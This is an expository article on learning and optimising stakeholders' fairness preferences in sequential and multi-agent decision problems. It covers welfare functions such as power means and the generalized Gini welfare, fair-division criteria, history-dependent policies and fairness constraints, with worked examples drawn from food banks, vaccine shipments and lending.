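# Learning stakeholders' fairness preferences in multi-agent and sequential decision-making

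## Decisions over time, many stakeholders, and the measures of fairness

Research on fairness in sequential decision-making spans economics, operations research and machine learning. It studies series of decisions that affect several people or groups, the stakeholders, whose interests at least partly conflict. Common examples are vaccine shipments, ride-hailing dispatch, traffic lights and hospital waiting lists. In each case, someone has to decide what a fair result would be, and there is usually no agreed answer. Some researchers take a measure of fairness as given and search for decisions that score well on it. Others try to learn which measure the stakeholders prefer, either by asking them questions (elicitation) or by studying choices people have already made.

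Food donation shows most of the difficulties. In Indiana, a programme called Food Drop redirects truckloads of edible food rejected by supermarkets to food banks instead of landfills. An employee of the non-profit behind the programme used to match each truck to a food bank by hand, and Mertzanidis, Psomas and Verma (2024), in *Automating Food Drop*, found the allocation lopsided. Purdue University's *Combating Food Insecurity with Award-Winning Research* (2025) reports that their automated replacement is now in use in the state. A driver fills in a form, an algorithm picks a food bank, and text messages arrange the delivery. Because the driver is waiting with a full truck, the decision has to be made before next week's donations are known. *Allocation in Practice* (2014), which studies a similar problem, notes that a food bank faces the same task every day with much the same charities, and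 that some charities can feed more clients than others. Sending each the same number of trucks would then give some people less food than others.

A single delivery round is similar. At each stop, the crew can give generously and risk running short later, or hold food back and risk leaving some unused. In *Making Food Distributions More Equitable*, Ansari describes this trade-off as constant in food banks' daily work.

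### The decision problem

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that give the chance of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R(s, a, s')$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on how the process got there. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each situation, possibly with some randomness. The return of one run is the discounted sum of its rewards,

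$$G = \sum_t \gamma^{t-1} r_t ,$$

and solving the problem ordinarily means finding the policy with the highest expected return. If the probabilities and rewards are known in advance, this is planning. If a system has to discover them by trial and error, it is reinforcement learning, as Weng (2019) explains in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*.

The delivery round has this structure. *Sequential Fair Allocation and Routing in Nonprofit Operations* (Gao, Iravani and Sinclair, 2026) models a truck that leaves its depot with a fixed load of food and visits several sites. The driver learns each site's demand only on arrival. The state is the food left on the truck, the demand at the current stop and the list of sites still to visit. The action is how much food to hand over and which site to visit next. The transition subtracts that amount from the load and draws the next site's demand from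 a known distribution. Each site's utility, which measures how well it does, is the fraction of its demand that it receives, called its fill rate.

Ten sites have ten fill rates, and a single reward function does not keep them separate. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen et al., 2024) therefore defines a multi-stakeholder Markov decision process, which has the states, actions and transitions of an ordinary one but a separate reward function $R_i$ for each stakeholder $i$. Every run then produces a return vector $(G_1, \dots, G_n)$ with one entry per stakeholder. The definition does not specify who takes the actions, so countries waiting for vaccine can be stakeholders in the shipping plan even if they play no part in making it.

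When stakeholders act, the model needs an action set for each of them. In the multi-agent version that Kumar and Yeoh (2025) use in *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation*, the agents' combined actions move the state, and the reward function returns a vector. Each action uses up resources, and the total cannot exceed the supply. A central arbitrator can enforce that limit by asking agents how much they value each action and then picking a feasible combination. Without an arbitrator, the agents act independently, and a rule such as first come, first served determines who gets a contested resource.

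Feeding America, the national network of food banks in the United States, has tried both arrangements. Until 2005 it assigned donations centrally, using its own estimate of need. *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast, 2016) describes how it then switched to an online auction in which food banks bid with an invented currency called shares. In KBIA's *How Feeding America uses auctions to distribute donations to food banks* (2025), a manager in Missouri describes bidding on truckloads almost every morning. A central allocator can aim for fairness directly, but in the auction each food bank pursues its own needs, so the organisation can influence fairness only through the rules, for instance by giving needier food banks more shares.

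### Welfare functions

Choosing between policies requires a way to rank their return vectors. Economists compare such vectors with a welfare function, which turns a list of utilities $u = (u_1, \dots, u_n)$ into one score for the group. Utilitarian welfare is the sum $\sum_i u_i$, or equivalently the average. Egalitarian welfare is the utility of the worst-off person, $\min_i u_i$. Nash welfare is the product $\prod_i u_i$, or its $n$-th root, the geometric mean.

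Suppose that a planner can choose among three policies, each of which reliably gives two people the returns below.

| Policy | Person 1 | Person 2 | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | **10** | 9 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 9 | **20** | 4 |
| C | 4.4 | 4.4 | 8.8 | 19.36 | **4.4** |

The sum is highest at A, the product at B and the minimum at C. All three outcomes are Pareto optimal, meaning that no move from one to another helps one person without hurting the other. Going from A to B lowers the group's total by one unit and leaves person 2 three units better off. Going from B to C takes 0.6 from person 1 and gives person 2 another 0.4. The three functions differ on whether either exchange is worth making.

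All three belong to one family, the power means:

$$M_p(u) = \left( \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^n u_i^{\,p} \right)^{1/p} .$$

At $p = 1$ this is the average. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and as $p$ goes to minus infinity it becomes the minimum. (For $p \le 0$, utilities must be positive.) A lower $p$ means more inequality aversion, so a more equal distribution can score higher despite a larger loss of total utility. In the example, A scores highest for $p$ between 1 and about 0.74, B from there down to about −2.65, and C below that. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) uses a weighted version in which each $u_i^{\,p}$ has a weight $w_i$ in place of $1/n$, so a food bank that serves twice as many people could count double.

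The power-mean family can be justified from first principles. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2022) lists the usual requirements. Raising someone's utility without lowering anyone else's should raise the score (monotonicity), and swapping people's names should leave it unchanged (symmetry). Under the Pigou–Dalton principle, the score should also rise when some utility moves from a better-off person to a worse-off one, provided the second does not end up better off than the first had been. Power means with $p$ below 1 satisfy this principle, but the plain average does not, because it ignores how utility is distributed. *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (2021) derives the power means from similar axioms.

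The minimum, at the far end of the range, counts only the worst-off person, so improving everyone else's situation can leave the score unchanged. Breaking ties by the second-worst-off person, then the third, fixes this but leaves a harder problem. Weng points out that the revised rule still ranks an outcome where everyone has 1 above one where one person has 0 and everyone else has 100.

Engineers often write the same family as alpha-fairness, $\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\sum_i u_i^{1-\alpha}$, with $\sum_i \log u_i$ at $\alpha = 1$. Tu, Adulyasak and Delage (2026), in *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, show that rescaling it gives a power mean with exponent $1 - \alpha$, so $\alpha = 1 - p$. The two versions rank outcomes identically, but the scale matters when a planner adds the score to another quantity, as in their taxi example, which combines the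 platform's fee revenue with a fairness score for drivers' earnings. If every driver earns 50, the power mean is 50, while the alpha-fair sum depends on $\alpha$ and the number of drivers.

The generalized Gini welfare takes a different route. It sorts the utilities from worst to best, $u_{(1)} \le \dots \le u_{(n)}$, and computes

$$W_w(u) = \sum_{i=1}^n w_i \, u_{(i)}, \qquad w_1 \ge w_2 \ge \dots \ge w_n \ge 0, \quad \sum_i w_i = 1 .$$

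Equal weights give the average, and putting all the weight on $w_1$ gives the minimum. With two people, the only choice is the weight on the worse-off person. Policy A is best when that weight is between 0.5 and about 0.57, B when it is between about 0.57 and 0.6, and C when it is above 0.6. B is therefore best over only a narrow range of these weights, though it is best over a wide range of the power means. Both families include the average and the minimum, but they describe different compromises in between, so a researcher who fits one of them to people's answers has already assumed something about which compromises people make. The standard algorithms rely on rewards that add up over time, so they don't work for any of these functions except the utilitarian sum.

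### Fair-division criteria

An older approach defines fairness by whether each person can accept their own bundle, without using a group score. A set $M$ of goods is divided among $n$ people, and person $i$ assigns a value $v_i$ to every bundle. Most results assume additive values, where a bundle is worth the sum of its items. This setting is a special case of the sequential one. Fan and colleagues present the goods one at a time as states, where the action is the choice of recipient and the reward is that person's value for the good.

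An allocation $(A_1, \dots, A_n)$ is envy-free if nobody prefers another's bundle to their own, so $v_i(A_i) \ge v_i(A_j)$ for every pair. It is proportional if each person gets at least $1/n$ of what they think the full set of goods $M$ is worth, so $v_i(A_i) \ge v_i(M)/n$. With additive values, envy-freeness implies proportionality. Neither is always possible when goods are indivisible. *Fair Division with Strictly Increasing Valuations* (Teh, 2026) gives the simplest example, in which two people want the only good. This impossibility motivates the weaker criteria.

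- Envy-freeness up to one good (EF1) tolerates envy if removing some single good from the envied bundle would end it: $v_i(A_i) \ge v_i(A_j \setminus \{g\})$ for some $g$ in $A_j$.
- Proportionality up to one good (PROP1) holds if each person would reach their $1/n$ share after adding one good that they did not get.
- The maximin share of a person is the most they could guarantee themselves by dividing all the goods into $n$ bundles and then taking the worst one: $\max_{(T_1,\dots,T_n)} \min_j v_i(T_j)$. An allocation meets this standard if everyone receives at least that much.

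*Fair Division of Indivisible Goods* (Amanatidis, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) gives an instance that distinguishes the criteria. The last two columns follow from the first five.

| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 | Good 4 | Good 5 | One third of total | Maximin share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 15 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 9.3 | 6 |
| Person 2 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 9.7 | 7 |
| Person 3 | 20 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 10.7 | 6 |

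No proportional allocation exists. Person 3 needs either good 1 or all of the other four goods, and taking those four would leave someone with nothing. If person 3 takes good 1, person 1 needs at least three of the remaining four goods and person 2 needs at least two. Giving goods 3 and 4 to person 1, goods 2 and 5 to person 2, and good 1 to person 3 satisfies EF1. Person 1 values their own bundle at 4 and person 2's at 9, but person 2's would be worth only 3 without good 5. However, 4 is less than person 1's maximin share of 6. If person 1 instead gets goods 4 and 5 and person 2 gets goods 2 and 3, the three bundles are worth 8, 10 and 20 to their owners, and everyone reaches their maximin share. Person 1 still has less than a third of the total value, but adding good 1 would make up the difference, so PROP1 holds.

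EF1 is always attainable. People can take turns picking their favourite remaining good, because someone later in the order can envy someone earlier only because of that person's first pick. Amanatidis and colleagues report that when valuations are additive, any allocation that maximises Nash welfare also satisfies EF1 and is Pareto optimal. This result is the clearest link between the two traditions. By contrast, with three or more people, some instances have no allocation that gives everyone their maximin share. EFX, a stricter version of EF1, requires the envy to disappear whichever good is removed. *EFX Need Not Exist* (2026) gives an example with three people, eight goods and non-additive values in which no allocation meets this requirement, and leaves the additive case open for more than three people.

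Envy-freeness needs less information than a welfare function in one respect. As Hosseini, Pathak and colleagues (2026) note in *Simultaneous Envy and Equitability Guarantees*, it compares bundles only within one person's own valuation, so doubling all of that person's values doesn't change whom they envy. But unlike a welfare function, it also requires each person's value for everyone else's bundle. The returns of policies A, B and C don't include those values, so we can't tell from them whether person 2 envies person 1.

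### Constraints and objectives

Any of these measures can enter a decision problem as a fairness objective, which is all or part of what the policy maximises, or as a fairness constraint, which the policy must meet while it maximises something else. *AdaFair-MARL* (2025) uses a constraint on workload $w_i$, the number of tasks that each of the $n$ agents in a team has completed. It requires Jain's index, $(\sum_i w_i)^2 / (n \sum_i w_i^2)$, to stay above a threshold. The index is 1 when all workloads are equal and falls to $1/n$ when one agent does everything.

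Jain's index for the returns of the three policies is 0.61 for A, 0.988 for B and 1 for C. Maximising the sum subject to an index of at least 0.9 picks B, and a threshold of 0.995 picks C. A policy below the threshold is rejected however large its total, and equality beyond the threshold doesn't count in a policy's favour. A constraint can also rule out every policy, as a requirement that each person get at least 5 would here. An objective always selects a policy, because it trades one goal against another at some rate. Kumar and Yeoh make the rate explicit by maximising $(1-\beta)$ times total utility plus $\beta$ times a fairness score.

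Chen and Hooker (2022), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, prefer objectives because anyone who chooses a welfare function has to defend the trade-off between equity and efficiency openly, while limits on bias between groups provide no principle for making that trade-off. This argument is good when the planner can defend a value of $p$ or $\beta$, but a charity's board may find it much easier to agree on a constraint such as "no site below half its demand".

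The objective can also differ from the measure people later use to judge the result. Gao and colleagues optimise versions of the worst-off site's fill rate, then measure unfairness as the gap between the best and worst fill rates. In their simulations, improving the objective did not always narrow the gap.

### What may be unknown

The definitions so far require the planner to know their inputs. In practice, four inputs may be missing, and an error in any of them can lead a system to optimise a different objective from the one its stakeholders hold. Researchers call this mismatch misspecification.

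The planner may not know each person's utility. Chen and Hooker mention quantities received, financial benefit and, in health care, quality-adjusted life years, and these measures need not agree. The units matter as much as the choice of measure. Suppose the planner has understated person 2's utility by half, so that the true returns are (9, 2), (5, 8) and (4.4, 8.8). The sum now picks C and the minimum picks B, but the product still picks B, because rescaling one person's utility multiplies every product by the same factor. That makes Nash welfare attractive when nobody knows how to compare units between people. However, Gao and colleagues point out that a rule unaffected by scale also ignores the size of each site's demand, so it does not suit planners who care about fill rates.

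The welfare function may be unknown even when the utilities are known. Public health officials who closed and reopened schools during the Covid-19 pandemic presumably weighed medically vulnerable people against pupils and parents, but they never published a formula. Pardeshi and colleagues ask whether one could infer the welfare function from such decisions. Each choice narrows the range of $p$. If the power mean is the right family, an official who picks B from the three policies has a $p$ between −2.65 and 0.74. The inference also depends on having the right utilities. An official who picks C might be extremely averse to inequality, or might be adding up utilities and counting person 2's double, and one cannot tell which from the choice alone.

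Whether an allocation looks fair can also depend on when it is assessed. Alamdari and colleagues compare two ways of shipping 80,000 vaccines to two countries over four months. In one plan, the first country receives 20,000 a month for two months, and then the second country does. In the other, each country receives 10,000 every month. Both plans end with 40,000 vaccines per country, but two months into the first plan, one country has 40,000 and the other has none. They call fairness long-term when it is assessed at the end, periodic when it is assessed at regular intervals, and anytime when it is assessed at every step. Bounded fairness ties the assessment to events, such as every millionth dose delivered. For food deliveries, the right interval depends on whether the deliveries repeat. Gao and colleagues recommend one objective for one-off disaster relief, where a site that loses out has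 no later round to make up for it, and another for weekly food bank rounds.

Finally, someone has to decide who counts as a stakeholder. Chen and Hooker list the applicants, the bank, its stockholders and the community at large as stakeholders in mortgage lending, then keep only the applicants for simplicity. Food Drop affects truck drivers, who want a short detour, as well as food banks. Adding a stakeholder can change which policy is chosen. If a driver gets 2 under policies A and B and 3 under C, the products become 18, 40 and about 58, so C replaces B as the policy with the highest Nash welfare, although nothing has changed for the original two people.

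### Fairness preferences and self-interest

A fairness preference is a person's ranking of outcomes for the whole group by how fair they are. It is distinct from what that person wants for themselves. Person 1 does best under A and person 2 does best under C, but person 1 may think C is the fairest of the three and still hope for A. In the notation above, person 1's hope concerns $u_1$ and their fairness judgment concerns $W$. Two people can agree completely on $W$ while wanting opposite things. An outside planner who receives no share can still have a fairness preference.

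Questions put to stakeholders do not always separate their views on fairness from their personal interests. In *Fair Like Us*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) compare answers to "Do you find your share acceptable?" with decisions to keep a bundle or swap it for someone else's. People who refuse a swap may be content with the division, or they may just like the items they have. Asking people about others' shares removes the personal stake, but they know less than the recipients about what those shares are worth to them.

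Some fairness preferences concern how a decision is made rather than its outcome. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) argues that work on multi-agent learning has reduced fairness to utilities and inequality and has left out whether everyone had an equal say in the decision. A person who cares about having an equal say could rank two policies with identical return vectors differently because one was chosen by vote and the other by an administrator.

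## Theory: writing fairness into a sequential decision problem

A planner who has settled on a welfare function still has to find the policy that scores best on it. For an ordinary Markov decision process, the usual method is dynamic programming, which finds the best action in every state by starting from the end and working backwards. It rests on the Bellman equation, which Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett (2023), in *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making*, give in essentially this form:

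$$V^*(s) = \max_{a} \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big].$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the highest expected return from state $s$ onwards. The best action has the largest sum of immediate reward and discounted future value. Rewards received before $s$ don't appear in the equation because they add the same amount to every option and so can't change which is best.

This reasoning also holds for any weighted sum of several people's rewards. It fails for a nonlinear welfare function $W$, because $W(\text{past} + \text{future})$ generally differs from $W(\text{past}) + W(\text{future})$. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) gives a two-person example. Person 1 has received 10 so far, person 2 has received nothing, and one decision remains. Action 1 gives rewards of (0, 10) and action 2 gives (5, 5). The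 planner uses a generalized Gini welfare with weight 0.8 on the worse-off person and 0.2 on the other. The last two columns below show what happens if person 2 starts ahead instead.

| | Future rewards | Score of future rewards alone | Totals after (10, 0) | Score | Totals after (0, 10) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | (0, 10) | 2 | (10, 10) | **10** | (0, 20) | 4 |
| Action 2 | (5, 5) | **5** | (15, 5) | 7 | (5, 15) | **7** |

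Scoring only future rewards leads to action 2, which is right if person 2 is ahead but wrong if person 1 is. The state and available actions are the same either way, so the best action depends on what each person has already received. Nash welfare and the minimum give the same rankings as the Gini score here. The utilitarian sum is 20 in all four cases, so history does not affect it.

A policy that ignores history can achieve much lower Nash welfare than one that uses it. In an example from Fan and colleagues, one of $n$ people, chosen at random, first receives 1. The planner then picks one person to leave out and gives 1 to everybody else. Leaving out the person who already has 1 gives everyone exactly 1, for a Nash welfare of 1. A stationary policy, whose action depends only on the current state, leaves out the right person in one run out of $n$ on average. In every other run somebody ends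 with nothing and the product is zero, so the expected Nash welfare is $1/n$, or 0.1 with ten people.

### Adding accumulated rewards to the state

The usual repair is to make the history part of the state. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, replace the state $s_t$ with the pair $(s_t, \mathbf{R}_t)$, where $\mathbf{R}_t$ lists the rewards each person has accumulated so far. After each action, the new rewards $\mathbf{r}_t$ go into the running totals, so $\mathbf{R}_{t+1} = \mathbf{R}_t + \mathbf{r}_t$. The enlarged problem has a single reward, the change in welfare:

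$$\tilde r_t = W(\mathbf{R}_t + \mathbf{r}_t) - W(\mathbf{R}_t).$$

In the example, the totals (10, 0) have a score of 2. Action 1 raises the score to 10, for a reward of 8, while action 2 raises it to 7, for a reward of 5. Over a whole run, each intermediate score is added once and subtracted once, so the rewards sum to $W(\mathbf{R}_T) - W(\mathbf{0})$, the final welfare minus a constant. The enlarged problem is again an ordinary Markov decision process, so the Bellman equation applies. With a discount factor below 1, the state must also include the current discount $\gamma^t$, which determines how much the next reward counts relative to the totals.

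Tracking past rewards makes the state space much larger. Alamdari and colleagues simulate a shop that bakes one doughnut per step for 100 steps and has five customers, each of whom may be present or absent at any step. This gives $2^5 = 32$ states. A tally of how many doughnuts each customer has received can take about 97 million values over the 100 steps, for a total of roughly 3 billion states. Two customers would need only 5,151 tallies, but ten would need about 47 trillion. These figures assume whole doughnuts. If rewards are fractions, such as a food bank's fill rate, the planner may also have to round the totals to keep the number of states finite.

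Siddique and colleagues avoid storing such a table by feeding the running totals into a neural network as extra inputs. Their method starts with a policy already trained to maximise total reward and uses the network's welfare estimates to shift that policy's action probabilities, so the policy needs no retraining. But the network must be trained on examples from across the enlarged state space, and a policy that nearly always takes the same action in a given state supplies too few. They therefore mix in some random actions when collecting the training data.

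Fan and colleagues keep the original states and store a table that holds, for each state and action, a vector of estimated future rewards with one entry per person. Their algorithm adds these estimates to each person's total reward so far and picks the action with the highest welfare. The table grows only in proportion to the number of people. They prove that the estimates converge, but not that the resulting policy is optimal, because each estimate is computed as if later choices will ignore the past. In two simulated tasks, driving a taxi and gathering resources, the algorithm still achieved higher Nash welfare than a stationary policy using the same table. Methods that train several agents at once have the same difficulty whenever their shared objective is nonlinear.

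### Fair outcomes or fair chances

When outcomes are random, the planner also has to decide whether to average over runs before or after applying the welfare function. Expected welfare, $\mathbb{E}[W(\mathbf{G})]$, applies the welfare function to each run's return vector $\mathbf{G}$ and then averages the scores. Welfare of expected returns, $W(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}])$, averages each person's return over runs and then applies the welfare function.

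Fan and colleagues compare two policies for dividing returns between two people. The first is a coin flip that gives them (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability. The second always gives them $(0.5-\varepsilon,\ 0.5-\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. Under the coin flip, each person's expected return is 0.5, so the Nash welfare of expected returns (as a geometric mean) is 0.5, slightly higher than the sure option's $0.5-\varepsilon$. But in every run one of them gets nothing, so the expected Nash welfare of the coin flip is 0, while that of the sure option is still $0.5-\varepsilon$. Jensen's inequality implies that, for any concave welfare function, expected welfare is never higher than the welfare of expected returns.

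Fan and colleagues defend expected welfare by arguing that a policy shouldn't count as fair if it is unfair in every run and fair only on average across runs. Siddique and colleagues argue that expected welfare cannot guarantee fairness, because the welfare function is nonlinear, and that a planner must optimise the welfare of expected returns instead. Nonlinearity explains why the two objectives differ, but it is not a reason to prefer either.

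A stronger argument for their position comes from indivisible goods. Suppose that one of two people must get a single organ for transplant. Every symmetric welfare function gives (1, 0) and (0, 1) the same value, so expected welfare is the same whether the planner flips a coin or always chooses person 1. Most people would see a difference between these policies, and welfare of expected returns reflects it, because the coin flip gives each person an expected return of 0.5, while always choosing person 1 gives person 2 an expected return of 0.

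The better option can depend on whether the same people go through many runs. If the same two people face Fan and colleagues' coin flip 100 times, each of them ends up with about 50. If a planner treats the whole series as one long run, its expected Nash welfare is about 49.7. The sure option yields $100(0.5-\varepsilon)$, which is 49 if $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, so the coin flip is now better under expected welfare too. In a one-off decision, no later runs can even out the results, so the planner has to choose between equal chances and equal outcomes.

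Maximising reward in the enlarged state space of Siddique and colleagues does not always maximise the objective they defend, the welfare of expected returns. As shown above, the rewards add up to $W(\mathbf{R}_T) - W(\mathbf{0})$ in each run, so their expected total is $\mathbb{E}[W(\mathbf{R}_T)] - W(\mathbf{0})$, which is expected welfare minus a constant. Siddique and colleagues derive this formula, then state that maximising it is equivalent to maximising the welfare of expected returns. The equivalence holds if outcomes are certain. For Gini welfare, it also holds if people rank in the same order, from worst-off to best-off, in every run. A random version of the earlier example shows that it fails in general. In this version, chance first gives the two people (10, 0) or (0, 10) with equal probability, and the planner then chooses between the same two actions.

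| Policy | Final totals in the two cases | Expected welfare | Welfare of expected returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always action 2 | (15, 5) or (5, 15) | 7 | **10** |
| Action 1 after (10, 0), action 2 after (0, 10) | (10, 10) or (5, 15) | **8.5** | 8.5 |

Dynamic programming on the enlarged states picks the policy in the second row, although welfare of expected returns favours always taking action 2. The same mismatch occurs in one of Siddique and colleagues' test environments, where they train for expected welfare but measure welfare of expected returns, by averaging the return vectors over evaluation runs and then applying the welfare function.

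The two objectives also require different kinds of policy. Expected returns depend only on how often a policy takes each action in each state at each step, and a randomised policy that uses just the current state and step number can reproduce any achievable set of these frequencies. Maximising the welfare of expected returns therefore requires randomness but no record of past rewards. In the example where the planner leaves one person out, choosing that person at random gives everybody an expected return of 1, a perfect score, even though somebody ends with nothing in most runs. Maximising expected welfare requires the record of past rewards, but once the state includes that record, randomising does not help.

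The two objectives also differ in how hard they are to optimise. Fan and colleagues prove that maximising expected Nash welfare is APX-hard, so no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the optimum unless P equals NP. Their proof uses the process described earlier, which presents indivisible goods one at a time. A near-optimal policy for that process would solve an allocation problem already known to be hard. An efficient method does exist for maximising the Nash welfare of expected returns. Giving a good to one of two people, each with probability one half, produces the same expected returns as splitting it equally between them, and divisible goods are much easier to allocate.

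Tu and colleagues show that when participants are interchangeable, such as identical taxis that start under the same conditions, randomly shuffling their names in any policy gives everyone the same expected return without changing the average. If the welfare function is concave and treats all names alike, shuffling can't lower the welfare of expected returns. The planner can therefore maximise average return and then use a rule that doesn't favour any name. The resulting policy is optimal for the average, Nash welfare and the minimum.

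That simplifies computation and lets the planner track how many taxis are in each situation instead of following each one. But it also means that inequality aversion doesn't affect which policy is chosen. Policies A, B and C from the previous section have returns (9, 1), (5, 4) and (4.4, 4.4). If the planner can randomly swap the two people's roles, A gives both an expected 5 and beats B and C under every power mean, although each run still leaves one person with 9 and the other with 1. A taxi company that wants drivers' actual earnings to be similar needs to maximize expected welfare or separately limit the spread of earnings.

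### When to assess fairness

Both objectives judge a run by its final totals. Alamdari and colleagues call fairness non-Markovian because it can depend on the whole history and not only on the latest state and action. They describe a fairness measure by a fairness scheme with three parts:

- A status function $U$ takes the history so far and returns a vector that shows how well each stakeholder is doing.
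- An aggregation function $W_{\text{ex}}$ turns a series of these vectors into one score.
- A filter $B$ equals 1 at the moments when fairness counts and 0 otherwise.

The score of a run is $W_{\text{ex}}(U_{t_1}, \dots, U_{t_k})$, where $t_1, \dots, t_k$ are the moments that pass the filter. A policy's score is the average of these scores over runs, so this approach is a form of expected welfare.

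Their vaccine example, described earlier, illustrates these parts with two plans for shipping 80,000 doses to two countries over four months. The consecutive plan supplies country 1 first and then country 2, while the parallel plan supplies both every month. Let the status be the doses each country has received so far, in thousands, and let the score at each assessment be the smaller of the two totals.

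| After month | Consecutive plan | Minimum | Parallel plan | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (20, 0) | 0 | (10, 10) | 10 |
| 2 | (40, 0) | 0 | (20, 20) | 20 |
| 3 | (40, 20) | 20 | (30, 30) | 30 |
| 4 | (40, 40) | 40 | (40, 40) | 40 |

Long-term fairness counts only the last row, so the plans tie at 40. Periodic fairness with a two-month period adds up the second and fourth rows, which gives 40 for the consecutive plan and 60 for the parallel one. Anytime fairness adds up all four, for scores of 60 and 100. Under bounded fairness, an assessment after every 40,000 doses would also fall in months 2 and 4 here, but a late shipment would delay a bounded assessment and not a periodic one.

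The status function matters as much as the timing. Alamdari and colleagues point out that scoring each moment separately doesn't record who was behind, so it can't account for two periods of unfairness in opposite directions that might cancel out. Their alternative is to measure how far each stakeholder is above or below the average at each moment, add up these gaps over time and penalise the squares of the sums. If status means doses received so far, country 1's gaps under the consecutive plan are 10, 20, 10 and 0, which sum to 40, so the plan incurs a penalty. If status means doses received in the current month, the gaps are 10, 10, −10 and −10, which sum to zero, so the consecutive plan scores as well as the parallel one. The planner has to decide whether country 2's later deliveries make up for its wait, and someone who cares about infections during the first two months would say they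 don't.

### Memory and FairQCM

To compute a policy for such a scheme, Alamdari and colleagues add a memory $m$ to the state and update it by the rule $m_{t+1} = \mu(m_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$. The new state space is $S \times M$, where $M$ is the set of possible memories. Standard algorithms apply if the pair $(s, m)$ is enough to determine everyone's status and the total score is a sum of scores at separate moments. The reward is $W(U)$ at moments that pass the filter and zero otherwise. Assessing fairness every $p$ steps also requires a counter that runs from 0 to $p-1$ and then restarts.

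The running totals in the earlier construction are one kind of memory. But that construction rewards changes in welfare, so only the final level of welfare affects the total reward. Alamdari and colleagues instead reward the level, so a month of inequality permanently lowers the total reward, even if later deliveries make the running totals equal.

They prove that finite memory is enough exactly when the status function takes finitely many values and a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, can work out the current value by reading the history one step at a time. A status function that records who received the last doughnut meets this condition. One that counts each person's doughnuts does not if the process can go on forever, but it does under any fixed time limit, because the counts can then take only finitely many values.

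Even a finite memory can make learning slow, because the algorithm must try actions in many combinations of state and memory. FairQCM, short for Fair Q-Learning with Counterfactual Memories, reduces the real experience this takes. It builds on Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of each action's long-run value and updates it after every step. Suppose the shop gives customer 3 a doughnut when that customer has already had two. The tally doesn't affect who comes to the counter next, so the algorithm can calculate what the same step would have been worth if customer 3 had already had nine, or none, and update its estimates for those cases too. One real step can yield many updates, although the number of states stays the same. The method requires a known memory rule and a known fairness score, so it doesn't directly apply if the score can only be learned from people's reactions to what actually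 happened.

Alamdari and colleagues prove that the version with a table of values converges to the optimal policy under the usual conditions for Q-learning. They also tested a neural network version in two simulations. In the doughnut shop, FairQCM reached higher Nash welfare than networks that had the same tally but no counterfactual updates, and higher than a recurrent network that had to learn what to retain from the past. The lending simulation measured fairness by the gap between the numbers of loans to two groups, and required the bank to make a profit of at least 10 per cent. All methods met the profit target, and FairQCM again had the best fairness score.

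### Fairness as a constraint

Another approach keeps a single reward and restricts which policies are allowed. *Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Gajane, Saxena and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes work that tries to counter societal bias, such as discrimination by race or gender, from work that enforces a fairness requirement in an allocation task, such as sharing network capacity. The survey notes that an algorithm can be optimal on the usual performance measure and still be unacceptably unfair.

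Deng, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints*, address societal bias. They model a decision maker, such as a lender, who accepts or rejects people from two groups, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, over a series of steps. Each person has visible features, such as a credit score, and a hidden qualification $y$, such as being able to repay. Both can change after a decision. The lender maximises its total expected reward subject to one of two constraints, which must hold at every step $h$. Demographic parity requires equal acceptance rates:

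$$\Pr(a_h = 1 \mid \alpha) = \Pr(a_h = 1 \mid \beta).$$

Equal opportunity requires equal acceptance rates among qualified people:

$$\Pr(a_h = 1 \mid y_h = 1, \alpha) = \Pr(a_h = 1 \mid y_h = 1, \beta).$$

The lender doesn't know in advance how people will respond to its decisions, so it can't meet either constraint exactly from the start. The algorithm allows a small gap between the groups and narrows it as it collects more data. Deng and colleagues prove that the shortfall in reward and the violation of the constraint both approach zero as the number of episodes grows. Each update requires solving an optimisation problem that is NP-hard in general, so in practice they solve relaxed versions.

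Such constraints compare the groups only at the current step. If the lender turned away most qualified people in one group last year, equal rates this year satisfy the constraint without making up for it. Equal rates also do not guarantee equal benefits. If more borrowers in one group default, their credit scores fall and they may be worse off than without the loan. Deng and colleagues acknowledge this problem and attribute it to a mismatch between the institution's reward and the groups' well-being. The constraint does not remove that mismatch, because the objective is still the lender's reward.

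Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2016) propose a merit-based rule in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, which shares its title with a paper by Weng. In their setting, actions represent choices between people, such as which group of applicants a firm hires from. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the firm's highest expected long-term reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The rule forbids choosing $a$ with higher probability than $a'$ unless $Q^*(s,a) > Q^*(s,a')$. It uses long-term reward because a rule based on immediate reward would forbid short-term sacrifices, such as the cost of trying out applicants from unfamiliar backgrounds. The rule also applies while the algorithm is still learning, because the applicants it rejects then are real people.

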